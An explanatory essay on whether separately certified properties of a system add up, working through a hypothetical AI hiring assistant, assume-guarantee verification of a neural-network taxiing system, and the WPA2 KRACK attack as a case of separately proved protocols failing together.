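# Whether separately certified properties add up to a trustworthy AI system

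## What a certificate claims and what it would mean for certificates to add up

Certifying an AI system means examining all or part of it and recording in writing that it has some desirable property, such as security or fairness. Auditors mostly work on one property or one part at a time. For example, one firm tries to break into the login page, and another compares the scores the system gives to men and women. But the people who buy the system, regulate it or live with its decisions want to know whether they can trust the whole system. Computer scientists use the word "composition" both for joining the parts and for inferring a claim about the system from claims about its parts.

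In an invented example, a hospital wants to buy a hiring assistant, software that reads job applications, scores them, draws up a shortlist and answers applicants' questions in a chat window. The vendor supplies four certificates, headed "secure", "fair", "private" and "safe". The hospital would like to conclude that the assistant has all four properties, and then that it is trustworthy. Both conclusions can follow from the claims under those headings if certain fairly exact conditions hold, but neither follows from the headings alone.

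### The four parts of a certificate

*Conformity assessment*, an explanatory page from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a certificate as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. This definition is a little narrow for AI, where much of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs and developers' own tests. Here, a certificate means any documented finding, based on stated evidence, that a named thing has a named property under stated assumptions. This includes proofs, test results and audits.

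That gives a certificate four parts. The thing examined is whatever the auditor actually had on the bench. (The term for it in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the "object" of conformity assessment, and it can be a material, a process or even a person.) The property is what the auditor found the thing to have. The assumptions are what the auditor took for granted about the inputs, the other parts or the conditions of use, and the evidence is the proof, test or inspection behind the finding. The hospital's four certificates might look like this:

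| Heading | Thing examined | Property | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Web service and database, release 3 | Outsiders cannot read or alter applications | Recruiters keep their passwords secret | Two weeks of attempted break-ins |
| Fair | Scoring model, version 2 | Men and women reach the shortlist at nearly equal rates | Future applicants resemble past ones | Scores for 10,000 past applications |
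| Private | Training run of the scoring model | The finished model gives away almost nothing about any one person in the training data | Each person appears in the data once | Mathematical proof |
| Safe | Chat model with its message filter | Applicants receive no abusive or dangerous replies | The filter can read every message | 5,000 hostile prompts, no failures |

The entries in the evidence column differ in strength. A correct proof establishes a property for every case that its assumptions cover. If a system passes all 5,000 test prompts, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.06 per cent, but only for prompts of the kind they sampled. That bound may not hold for an attacker's prompts, since an attacker has no reason to choose prompts the way the testers did.

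The assumption column lists the condition under which each certificate holds. The privacy proof, for example, shows that the model reveals almost nothing about any one person if each person appears in the data only once. Someone still has to show that the real data meets this condition, which is called discharging the assumption. The mathematician usually can't do this because they have never seen the data.

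### Two ways of adding up

A component certificate covers one part of a system, such as a model, a filter or a protocol, while a pillar certificate covers one property of the whole system. The hospital's fairness auditor examined only the scoring model, and the safety testers examined only the chat model and its filter. Their certificates therefore cover components, although they look like pillar certificates because their headings are the names of properties. The hospital still has to infer that the complete assistant has each property, and then that these properties together make it trustworthy.

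It makes sense to examine parts separately, because real systems are usually far too complex to analyse as a whole (*Formal approaches to information hiding*, 2011) and separate teams build the pieces anyway. If a hundred employers use the same scoring model, one careful audit of the model could in principle serve all of them. The danger is that no one goes on to examine the whole system. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue that AI assurance almost everywhere examines the model rather than the deployed system, and only once, before release. They are proposing a new certification scheme, so they have some stake in this diagnosis, but the hospital's table fits it reasonably well.

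A further problem with inferring trust from properties is that nobody has settled the list of properties. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, compared five well-known lists. Of the hospital's four headings, privacy and fairness appear on all five lists, safety appears on three, and security appears by name on only one. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* that writers typically present the properties as a set that a trustworthy system has all at once. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its guidance chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that handling them individually will not ensure trustworthiness.

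### The case that works, and four ways to lose it

Suppose two auditors examine one system. The first shows that it has property P whenever condition A holds, and the second shows that it has property Q whenever condition B holds. By the meaning of "and", the system has both P and Q whenever A and B both hold. So when the auditors examined the same unchanged system under the same conditions, their findings add up without further proof, and the same argument works for any number of properties.

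If all four certificates described the complete assistant, release 3, installed the way the hospital will install it, the hospital could rely on the four properties together without further tests. It would only be less confident in all four certificates together than in each one alone. If the hospital gives each certificate a 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all four are correct could be as low as 80 per cent, because four separate 5 per cent risks of error can add up to 20 per cent. This loss of confidence is real but modest, and better evidence reduces it.

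Most of the trouble comes from the words "same unchanged system under the same conditions", and the rest from the step to "trustworthy". Things go wrong in four ways:

- The certificates describe different versions or different parts. The fairness auditor tested version 2 of the scoring model, and the vendor now ships version 3.
- The rest of the system does not meet an assumption of one certificate. The safety testers assumed that the filter can read every message, and release 3 encrypts messages before they reach the filter.
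- A change for the sake of one property alters another. The engineers add random noise during training to protect privacy, and the scores become less accurate for small groups of applicants.
- The list of properties leaves something out. No auditor checked whether the applicants with high scores turn out to be good at the job.

An out-of-date version can be more than a clerical problem. A consultant on underwater robots told Bosch and colleagues about a $5 million vehicle whose engineers had extended its autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In the next trial, it strayed off course after the third obstacle and set off its own kill switch. The earlier tests were still good evidence about the vehicle as it was before the change.

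Unmet assumptions are harder to spot because each team can be right about its own part. Encryption is good for security, but the security testers had no reason to think about the chat filter, nor the safety testers to ask what the next release would encrypt. Someone has to read both certificates alongside the system's design, and neither team has that job. If the two sets of conditions cannot hold at once, the combined statement is still true but useless, because it describes a situation that never arises.

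The privacy example is also realistic. NIST notes that where data are sparse, privacy-enhancing techniques can reduce accuracy, which can affect decisions about fairness. The remedy is to retest the other properties after each change made for one of them, which is tedious and expensive. A vendor who skips this holds certificates for several slightly different versions of the system but sells only one of them.

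A set of certificates can also omit a property that matters. The hospital could hold four flawless certificates for the complete assistant, correctly conclude that it has all four certified properties, and still not know whether it picks good nurses. None of the four headings covers "valid and reliable," which NIST's scheme treats as the base for the other characteristics. The practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed also put this first. For them, a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. Papakonstantinou and colleagues go further and want evidence of benefit, arguing that a system can meet every requirement of the main governance frameworks and still do its users no measurable good. It is debatable whether a certificate should have to promise a benefit, but the case for buyers asking about one is stronger.

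### Properties of one run and properties of many

Nothing so far has depended on what kind of property the auditor certified. Once parts join, it matters a good deal.

An auditor can judge some properties by looking at one run of the system at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a standard example, the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single run that contains such a write violates the rule, and a system has the property if none of its runs contains one. This is called a trace property, because a run is also called a trace.

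Equal treatment is different because one run of the hiring assistant shows only what happened to one applicant. The auditor has to compare runs to tell whether men and women reach the shortlist at equal rates. Confidentiality also requires comparing runs, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output could have been if the secret had been different. Properties of this kind are called relational properties. They belong to a wider class of properties of whole systems, which Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties.

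Their definitions use the set T of all runs that a system can produce. A trace property P is a set of acceptable runs, and the system has it when every run in T is also in P, written T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable *systems*, and the system has it when T as a whole is a member of H, written T ∈ H. The argument from "and" holds for both. If T ⊆ P and T ⊆ Q, then T lies inside the overlap of P and Q, and if T is a member of both H and K, then it is a member of their overlap. So for one unchanged system, certificates add up in the same way for both kinds of property.

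Removing runs from T can break a relational property but not a trace property. If every run in T is acceptable, so is every run in a smaller set, whereas a relational property may depend on a run that was removed. Joining parts often removes runs, because a part that could once receive any input now receives only what its neighbours send. This is one reason why the assume-guarantee rule, the best-known way of combining proofs about parts and the one in the aircraft case that comes next, suits trace properties.

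Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit, with nothing fixing in advance which of the three it will do. The system satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets, because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. If we remove every run except those in which it outputs the secret, the system has no new behaviour, but it now reveals the secret every time.

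The hiring assistant can lose its fairness in much the same way. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the assistant shortlists 40 of each. The hospital then puts a filter in front of it that rejects anyone with a gap in employment. If the filter removes 10 of those 40 men and 20 of those 40 women, the shortlist falls to 30 men and 20 women, though the assistant's scores have not changed. A ban on network writes after file reads would still hold with the filter in place.

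How the parts connect also matters. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, studied a family of confidentiality properties and found that they generally still hold when two parts run side by side or when one feeds the other, but generally fail when the second part also sends output back to the first. He illustrates this with an example from another security researcher, McCullough. Two machines process confidential jobs. When a public "cancel" signal arrives, a machine with no job pending may announce "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. One machine's announcement reveals nothing by itself, since the machine may have had no confidential jobs or may have finished them all. But if the two are connected so that each passes its finished jobs to the other, a confidential job that enters is always pending in one of them, and they can never both make the announcement. An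 outsider who sees both announcements therefore knows that no confidential job came in. McLean calculates that if an idle machine makes the announcement half the time, the pair leaks about 0.17 bits per signal, even under assumptions where neither machine leaks anything alone.

Some relational certificates do combine. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, compared two confidentiality conditions. The weaker one, which several practical tools enforce, lets a secret affect whether the program's public work makes progress, and two parts that each meet it can form an insecure system. The stronger one forbids that influence and still holds when parts that meet it are combined. Clarkson and Schneider show that if every violation of a relational property shows up in a finite number of partial runs, a system that has the property keeps it when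 runs are removed. "Two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex get the same score" is such a property, since one offending pair is enough to refute it and removing runs cannot create a pair.

A hospital that plans to connect the assistant to other software might therefore prefer a pairwise fairness certificate. That certificate would be sturdier, but it covers a different kind of fairness. The filter for employment gaps passes the pairwise test because it never uses anyone's sex, yet the shortlist still has thirty men and twenty women.

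## An aircraft taxiing by neural network: proofs about parts that do combine

"The aircraft never leaves the taxiway" is a trace property, because an observer can judge it by watching one run at a time. That makes it a good candidate for a proof built from proofs about the system's parts, even when one part is a neural network. Boeing has built an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway, and researchers at NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere have used it as a test case for such proofs.

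The system is a loop of four parts. A camera on the aircraft takes a picture of the taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses the picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to choose whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft then moves according to its dynamics (the equations for its motion), and the camera takes the next picture. Boeing gave the researchers two safety limits. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its angle to the line must not exceed 35 degrees, because it would be hard to steer back from a larger angle.

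The controller and the dynamics are conventional engineering, and established tools can exhaustively check a simplified model of them. The network is much harder to check because it has 24 layers and its input is a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels. The number of possible pictures has more than half a million digits, which is too many to check, and nobody has a formula for which of them a camera on a real taxiway will produce.

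### The assume-guarantee rule

Let M₁ be the controller and the dynamics, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the safety property. M₁ does not guarantee P by itself, because a controller that receives nonsense will steer off the taxiway. The proof therefore needs an assumption A about what M₂ sends to M₁. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest form of the rule:

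> If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

The triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Writing "true" in place of A means that nothing is assumed, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means M₁ and M₂ running together. In words, if M₁ guarantees P whenever A holds, and M₂ guarantees A, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

The rule is valid because M₁ guarantees P when A is true, and M₂ makes A true in the combined system. It lets one team work on M₁ without examining the network, while another works on M₂ without knowing how an aircraft turns. If Boeing replaces the network, only the proof about M₂ has to be redone.

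Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, Cliff Jones, and Amir Pnueli developed this kind of reasoning in the first half of the 1980s for programs that run side by side. Engineers now call a part's assumptions and guarantees its "contract", and some researchers want to write contracts for language-model agents too.

In the rule above, the proof about M₂ assumes nothing, but often the proof about each part assumes what the other proof establishes. Suppose the network is accurate as long as the aircraft is on the taxiway, and the aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as the network is accurate. Both statements can be true of an aircraft that ends up on the grass, because if the network becomes inaccurate at the same moment the aircraft leaves the taxiway, neither condition holds. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, note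 that rules for circular cases need an inductive argument, for example over time. Here, the argument could assume that the aircraft starts on the taxiway, that each estimate is accurate if the aircraft is on the taxiway when the camera takes the picture, and that the aircraft is on the taxiway at the next step if every estimate so far was accurate. Then there can be no first failure, and so there is no failure.

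### What the network has to get right

The main difficulty in using the rule is finding A. If A is too strong, no real network will satisfy it, and if it is too weak, M₁ no longer guarantees P. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) computed the *weakest* assumption automatically. This A excludes exactly the networks that would make the system unsafe, so M₂ satisfies A if and only if M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P.

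The analysis used a simplified model of the aircraft. The coarsest version has three possible positions (left, centre and right) and three possible headings (angled left, straight and angled right), and the aircraft starts at the centre, heading straight. When the controller was given perfect estimates, the aircraft never breached a limit, so any breach would have to come from bad estimates. The next step was to allow any estimate. An algorithm marks every breach as an error, traces it back through the dynamics and the controller to the estimate that caused it, and forbids that estimate in that situation. All other estimates are allowed.

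The resulting condition is more lenient than requiring the network to be accurate. If the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and angled right, it has to turn left at once. Of the nine possible estimates, three make the controller turn left: "right, angled right", "right, straight" and "centre, angled right". Only the first is correct, but all three are allowed because they produce the same command. The other six are forbidden. Boeing has used conditions like this one to help write the network's requirements, which is useful even without a finished proof.

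The method also works on finer grids. With 101 positions instead of three, the model of M₁ had 92,709 states, but the assumption had only 301, and the computer found it in 82 seconds.

That proved the first premise of the rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not prove the second premise, that the camera and the network satisfy the assumption. They judged a formal check infeasible because the network was too complex and because they had no precise mathematical model of the camera or of the light and weather in front of it.

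### Enforcing the assumption while the aircraft moves

The researchers could not prove the assumption, so they proposed enforcing it with a run-time monitor, a small program that reads each estimate as the aircraft taxis and aborts the run as soon as the estimates violate the assumption. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, which the network is there to estimate, so it must work from the estimates alone. This is possible in the coarse model because the starting point is fixed and each command has exactly one result. For example, if the aircraft is at the centre and an estimate makes the controller turn right, the aircraft must then be on the right and angled right, so the monitor aborts unless the next estimate makes the controller turn left. The researchers used a standard checking program to confirm that the aircraft in the model never breaches either limit when the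 monitor is in place.

This is a legitimate way to discharge an assumption, but it means the monitor can abort the run. Using measured error rates for two versions of the network, the researchers calculated how likely this is. For both versions, the probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although it rises much more slowly for the more accurate network. A system that is almost certain to stop before it reaches the gate may be safe but not worth buying.

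The guarantee also depends on conditions outside the network. Stopping has to be safe, which is plausible on a taxiway but less so on a runway in use. And the aircraft has to move as the model predicts. If it skids on a wet patch, the monitor will keep calculating from the wrong position.

Later work reduces the trade-off between safety and usefulness. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network output a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses. A filter, called a shield, then permits only commands that are safe for every position in the set. In a model of the taxiing system, this shield made unsafe states less likely than one that used a single estimate. The shield can still end up permitting no command, and the chosen probability holds only if the pictures used to calibrate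 the sets resemble those the network receives in operation.

### Replacing the network by its error rates

Another way around the second premise is to settle for a probability. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a team with several of the same members, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake. Boeing supplied 11,108 pictures with known positions and headings. In 7,035 of them the aircraft was heading straight, and TaxiNet classed 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as angled left and 148 as angled right. The table therefore gives a probability of 4,748/7,035, or 0.675, that an aircraft heading straight is classed as straight. Researchers call such a table a probabilistic abstraction of the network. They can build it without looking inside the network, and its size doesn't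 depend on the network's size.

Replacing M₂ with the table turns the loop into a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next state. For a given state, the table gives the probability of each estimate, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics turn the command into a new state. The probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of the probabilities of all the estimates that lead there. A standard program can calculate how likely the aircraft is to breach a limit within a given number of steps.

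A single table for all conditions hid how much TaxiNet's accuracy varied with lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) sorted Boeing's pictures by lighting in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright pictures, 53.87 per cent of the dark ones and about 70 per cent overall. In the dark pictures of an aircraft at the centre and heading straight, the network gave the correct estimate 499 times and "centre, angled left" 621 times.

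They therefore built one Markov chain for bright light and one for dark. A stretch of 20 steps in one kind of light is a *scenario*, and they summarised each scenario by two sets of numbers:

- **b** gives, for each starting state, the probability that the aircraft breaches a limit during the scenario.
- **A** gives, for each starting state, the probability of ending the scenario in each possible state without a breach. (This A is a table of numbers, unrelated to the assumption A.)

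If scenario 2 follows scenario 1, the probability of a breach somewhere along the way is

> b₁ + A₁b₂

because the aircraft either breaches a limit in the first scenario, or gets through the first and breaches a limit in the second. Take an imaginary system with only one safe state. If b₁ = 0.01, then A₁ = 0.99, and if b₂ = 0.05, the combined probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595.

With one state, the formula does little more than correct the naive sum of 0.06. A₁ matters more in the TaxiNet model, which has fifteen states (five positions and three headings), because it records where the aircraft is likely to be when the light changes. The table below gives the results for two consecutive scenarios. Each figure is the highest probability of a breach for any start that fits the description with at least 90 per cent probability.

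| Light in the two scenarios | Starts at the centre, heading straight | Starts near the centre | Starts on the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| One pooled table throughout | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The second and third rows contain the same two scenarios in a different order. For a start near the centre, the probability of a breach is 0.371 if the dark scenario comes second and 0.570 if it comes first. If each scenario's certificate gave only a failure probability, p and q, the natural way to combine them, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), would give the same answer in either order. The summaries combine correctly because each one describes the state the aircraft is in when the scenario ends, as well as the risk along the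 way.

The last row shows how averaging over conditions distorts the risk. For an aircraft that starts at the centre, heading straight, the pooled table gives a risk of about 31 per cent, which is ten times the risk in bright light and just over half the risk in the dark.

A designer may not know in advance how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues proved a rule that covers scenarios in any order. Suppose that whenever the aircraft's likely state meets a condition φ at the start of a scenario, the probability of failure in that scenario is at most ε, and if the aircraft gets through, its likely state meets φ again. Then the probability of failure over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This is assume-guarantee reasoning applied over time, since each scenario assumes φ and guarantees it for the next.

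How useful the rule is depends on ε. For bright scenarios alone, ε could be set to 0.01, so a run of ten fails with a probability of at most 9.6 per cent. For an arbitrary mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε was 0.306, and the bound passes 80 per cent after five. A second case study used a simulated model racing car. On straight segments of track ε was 0, so any number of perfectly safe segments in a row is still perfectly safe. Tracks made of straights and right turns had ε = 0.13, but allowing left turns raised it to 0.74, so a designer could reasonably certify the car only for tracks without left turns.

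Analysing the system in parts also saves time. Computing the summaries for the taxiing system took about 80 seconds and had to be done only once. Joining them then took almost no time. Analysing a run of 64 bright scenarios without this method took 482 seconds, and a different run would have needed a new analysis.

### A proof about a model

All of these combinations are sound, but they certify only a model of the system. The work on lighting uses a fifteen-state model of an aircraft, in which a table of frequencies replaces the camera and the network. Watson and colleagues advise readers not to take the error probabilities too seriously, because the models are so coarse. The 0.030 in the table is therefore not a forecast for a real aircraft on a sunny day. The comparisons between rows are probably more reliable than the individual figures.

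The model matches the real world only if three assumptions hold. The pictures have to be a representative sample of what the camera will see. The error rates have to be the same throughout each cell of the grid, although a cell covers more than three metres of taxiway. Errors in successive pictures also have to be independent, given the position, heading and lighting. This last assumption is the most doubtful.

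The pooled row in the table is misleading largely because it is calculated as if the lighting were drawn again at random at each step, when darkness actually lasts from one picture to the next. Sorting the pictures by lighting fixes this problem. Rain on the lens or glare from a low sun would also last across pictures, but neither has its own table.

Ignoring the variation within cells can be just as serious. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They used 181,000 observations to measure how often the network detected the obstacle at different distances, then ran the braking system 500 times, and the car crashed in 330 of those runs. A model built from the plain detection rates gave a range for the probability of safety that never contained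 the true value, however they divided up the distances. When they widened the rates to allow for sampling error and for variation within each band of distance, the range contained the true value every time. Engineers can therefore make error-rate models reliable if they accept less precise answers.

Other researchers have returned to the premise that looked infeasible in 2023. They replace only the camera, with a learned image generator, and keep the real network in the proof. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this approach to an emergency braking system. Of 10,000 regions of starting states, they proved 6,536 safe and found an unsafe start in each of the other 3,464, whereas an earlier method had left 38 per cent undecided. They also built a more faithful image generator for a taxiing system.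 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also includes an image-based taxiing controller among its test problems. The network is thus becoming less of an obstacle, at least when it is small, but the camera remains one. Akinwande and colleagues trained their generators on simulated pictures, and they note that no formal guarantee connects a generator to the camera it replaces.

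Someone has to check whether the pictures at a particular airport resemble the ones behind the proof. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a way to do this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the ranges the proof assumed. In a simulated navigation task, this probability was between 65 and 78 per cent in four tests where nothing had changed. It was zero in all ten tests where a biased sensor had cut the success rate to about half or less. The method looks promising for large changes, but they excluded smaller biases from the comparison because they could not be sure whether the proof still covered them. The reported probability is also a median over the system's states, so the match may be worse in up to half of them. For TaxiNet,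 this check would mean collecting new pictures at each airport, in each kind of light, before anyone relied on the proof there.

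## Wi-Fi encryption: two protocols proved secure separately and broken together

The researchers in the taxiing case knew which premise they had not proved. In Wi-Fi encryption, a similar gap went unnoticed for more than a decade, even though specialists had proved both main parts of the system secure.

Many homes and offices use WPA2, part of the IEEE's 802.11 standard, to encrypt traffic between the router and devices such as phones. When a phone joins the network, a handshake gives it and the router a fresh secret key. An encryption protocol then uses that key to protect what they send each other.

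### The handshake and the counter

Before the handshake, the phone and the router already share a secret, which in a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. They then exchange four messages:

1. The router sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone picks its own random number, computes the session key from both numbers and the shared secret, and sends its number to the router.
3. The router computes the same session key and sends the phone a second key, the group key, for broadcasts to every device on the network.
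4. The phone confirms that it has received message 3.

The session key is never sent over the air. After sending message 4, the phone *installs* the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. The router does the same when it receives message 4.

The usual encryption protocol combines the key with a packet number to produce a string of random-looking bits, the keystream s. It encrypts the message m as c = m ⊕ s, where ⊕ gives 1 in each position where the two strings differ and 0 where they agree. The receiver computes the same s and recovers m as c ⊕ s. The packet number starts at zero when the device installs the key and rises by one with each packet.

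Cryptographers call such a number a nonce, short for "number used once", and the "once" is a strict requirement. If two packets have the same key and the same number, they also have the same keystream, and

> c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The keystream has cancelled out, so an eavesdropper who knows or can guess the first message can read the second. Whiting, Housley and Ferguson, who designed the CCM encryption method, warned in *Counter with CBC-MAC (CCM)* (2003) that reusing a nonce with the same key "destroys the security properties of this mode".

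### What the two proofs covered

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, proved that the handshake keeps the session key secret and lets the phone and the router each be sure of the other's identity. They proved each section of the protocol separately, then joined the proofs using a logic built for that purpose. Stanford Security Lab's *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)* presents this logic as a departure from "traditional folk wisdom in computer security" and reports that work with it uncovered serious vulnerabilities in the Wi-Fi standard, which IEEE then fixed. But slides by Mitchell, a co-author of the proof, list four parts of the standard and state that the proof covers the first three, alone and in various combinations. The part left out is data encryption.

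That part had its own proof. Jonsson (2002), in *On the Security of CTR + CBC-MAC*, considered an attacker who can have any messages encrypted and tries to tell the results from random bits. If the underlying cipher is sound, the attacker's advantage over guessing is at most about q²/2¹²⁸, leaving out a constant factor, where q is the number of times the cipher runs. After a trillion runs, q²/2¹²⁸ is less than one in a hundred trillion.

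Jonsson's proof assumes that the rest of the system provides a random key unknown to the attacker and never repeats a nonce under the same key. He built the nonce condition into his model, which rejects any request that reuses a nonce, and left key exchange out of scope.

The handshake proof established most of the first assumption, but nobody proved the second. The counter returns to its starting value whenever the device installs a key, so the second assumption holds only if no device ever installs the same key twice. It probably looked too obvious to need a proof, since a counter that only goes up cannot repeat a value.

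### How a repeated message reset the counter

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that devices do install the same key twice, and that an attacker can make them do it. They named the technique KRACK, for key reinstallation attack.

Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains how the attack works. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so a router that does not receive message 4 sends message 3 again. Under the standard, the phone accepts the repeated message even if it has already installed the key. It then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter, so its next packets carry numbers it has already used.

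The attacker only has to stop message 4 from reaching the router. To do this, they copy the network onto another radio channel, lure the phone there and relay messages in both directions, leaving out the ones they choose. They can also delay the repeated message 3 for as long as they like, which lets them control how many packet numbers repeat. Some devices may have reset their counters with no attacker present, because background noise can also block message 4.

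Every device that Vanhoef tested was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. An attacker could decrypt and replay packets under the usual encryption protocol, and could also forge them under two others in the standard. Windows and iOS escaped the main attack because they violated the standard by ignoring a repeated message 3. Some Linux and Android devices were the most vulnerable. They wiped the key from memory after installing it, apparently because of a remark in the standard, so when message 3 arrived again they installed an all-zero key.

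The main conclusions of both proofs still hold. The attack does not reveal the session key that the phone and the router agreed on, and the attacker cannot impersonate either of them in the handshake. CCM is still secure for anyone who never repeats a nonce. Vanhoef blames the models behind the proofs, which do not specify when a device installs the key. One of his conference slides reads, "The combination was not proven secure!" The proofs lacked one of the premises required by the assume-guarantee rule from the taxiing case.

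However, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, found three simplifications in the handshake proof, any one of which would have hidden KRACK. The proof leaves out the properties of the encryption layer. It treats each protocol as a linear sequence of messages, with no way to return to an earlier step. It tracks only the group key counter and states that this counter always increases, which is false for devices that follow the standard.

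The cryptographer Matthew Green and one of his readers disagree about whether anyone should have caught this earlier. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), Green argues that nobody looked closely at the two parts together because it is "just plain hard", as the number of cases to check grows exponentially. The reader replied under the post that joining these proofs is not hard, and that the standards body could easily have had it done by requiring a proof before approval. The reader is right that the missing claim is simple. "No device uses the same packet number twice under one key" is a trace property that fits on one line. But Green is more convincing about the difficulty of proving it, because WPA2 has several mechanisms that install keys, and a proof has to cover all of them.

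### Proving the patched system as a whole

The first patches also left a weakness in how two mechanisms interacted. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their countermeasures would work, and IEEE adopted a slightly different one. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) got around the official defence in *Release the Kraken*. When a phone wakes from its power-saving sleep mode, the router sends it the current group key. An attacker could combine these wake-up messages with ordinary handshake messages to let the phone install a new group key and then trick it into reinstalling an older one.

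Cremers and colleagues therefore modelled the mechanisms together. Their model has seven state machines, each describing the steps a device can take and in what order. Two cover the four-message handshake (one for each side), two cover renewing the group key, one covers creating new group keys, and two cover sleep mode. Any number of phones and routers can run them at once, and the attacker controls the whole network.

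Tools of this kind traditionally assume that an attacker can decrypt a message only by knowing the key. Cremers and colleagues added a rule that an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce learns the key. KRACK does not reveal the key, so the rule overestimates the attacker, which is safer than underestimating it. With this rule, the model no longer relies on Jonsson's assumption that nonces never repeat.

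Without countermeasures, the model reproduced the KRACK attacks. With two of the countermeasures proposed by Vanhoef and Piessens, a computer-checked proof showed that the session and group keys stay secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. The first countermeasure forbids a device from resetting the counter of a currently installed key, and the second requires a phone to delete its group key before going to sleep. The proof was the first security argument of any kind for the patched WPA2 as a whole.

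In slides on the project, Medinger, Kiesl and Cremers estimate that the work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard, which is more than 3,000 pages long. The analysis needed about 70 intermediate statements. A computer can check them in around two hours, with some human guidance for three of them. Nearly all of that time goes to the two statements that cover the assumption nobody had proved before, that neither the phone nor the router reuses a nonce.

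A year of one person's work is easy to justify for a protocol used all over the world, and is surely less than it took to patch the devices. It would be harder to justify for an ordinary product that changes every few months. Even this proof covers only a model of the design, not manufacturers' mistakes such as Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips go on transmitting after a device had disconnected. Cremers and colleagues also left open whether an attacker can still make a phone reinstall a group key and accept old broadcasts a second time.

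The work needed to verify mechanisms together depends heavily on the design. Cremers and colleagues write that the interactions in WPA2 offer "little hope for modular reasoning". They suspect this is why nobody had analysed it in such detail before, although other researchers had closely studied TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections. Several mechanisms in WPA2 share the same nonces and counters, so a claim about one usually involves the others too.

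### Definitions that survive being connected

KRACK exploited an assumption that nobody had checked. Confidentiality can also fail without an unchecked assumption, because the definition of "leaks nothing" may be too weak to guarantee that systems that each meet it will still leak nothing when connected. Daryl McCullough discovered this in the 1980s, and his example was the two job-processing machines that McLean later analysed.

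The definition in question is called noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed it in 1982 for systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Let w be a sequence of inputs, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the confidential ones. The system has the property if, for every w,

> public output(w) = public output(purge(w))

An outsider then sees exactly what they would have seen if there had been no confidential inputs. Many systems also make choices that the inputs do not determine, and the natural extension of the property to these systems is weaker. It requires that, for every run and every change to the confidential inputs, some possible run with the changed inputs looks the same from outside.

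When one of McCullough's machines outputs "nothing to cancel", an observer can't tell whether it had any confidential jobs, because it may have already finished them. Once the two machines pass their finished jobs to each other, that explanation can no longer be true of both.

McCullough's remedy was a stronger definition called restrictiveness. It requires that the states of a system can be sorted into groups that satisfy three conditions:

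- A confidential input never moves the system out of its current group.
- The same public input takes all the states in a group to states that again share a group.
- Any public output that is possible from one state in a group is possible from all the others, perhaps after some confidential outputs, and the resulting states again share a group.

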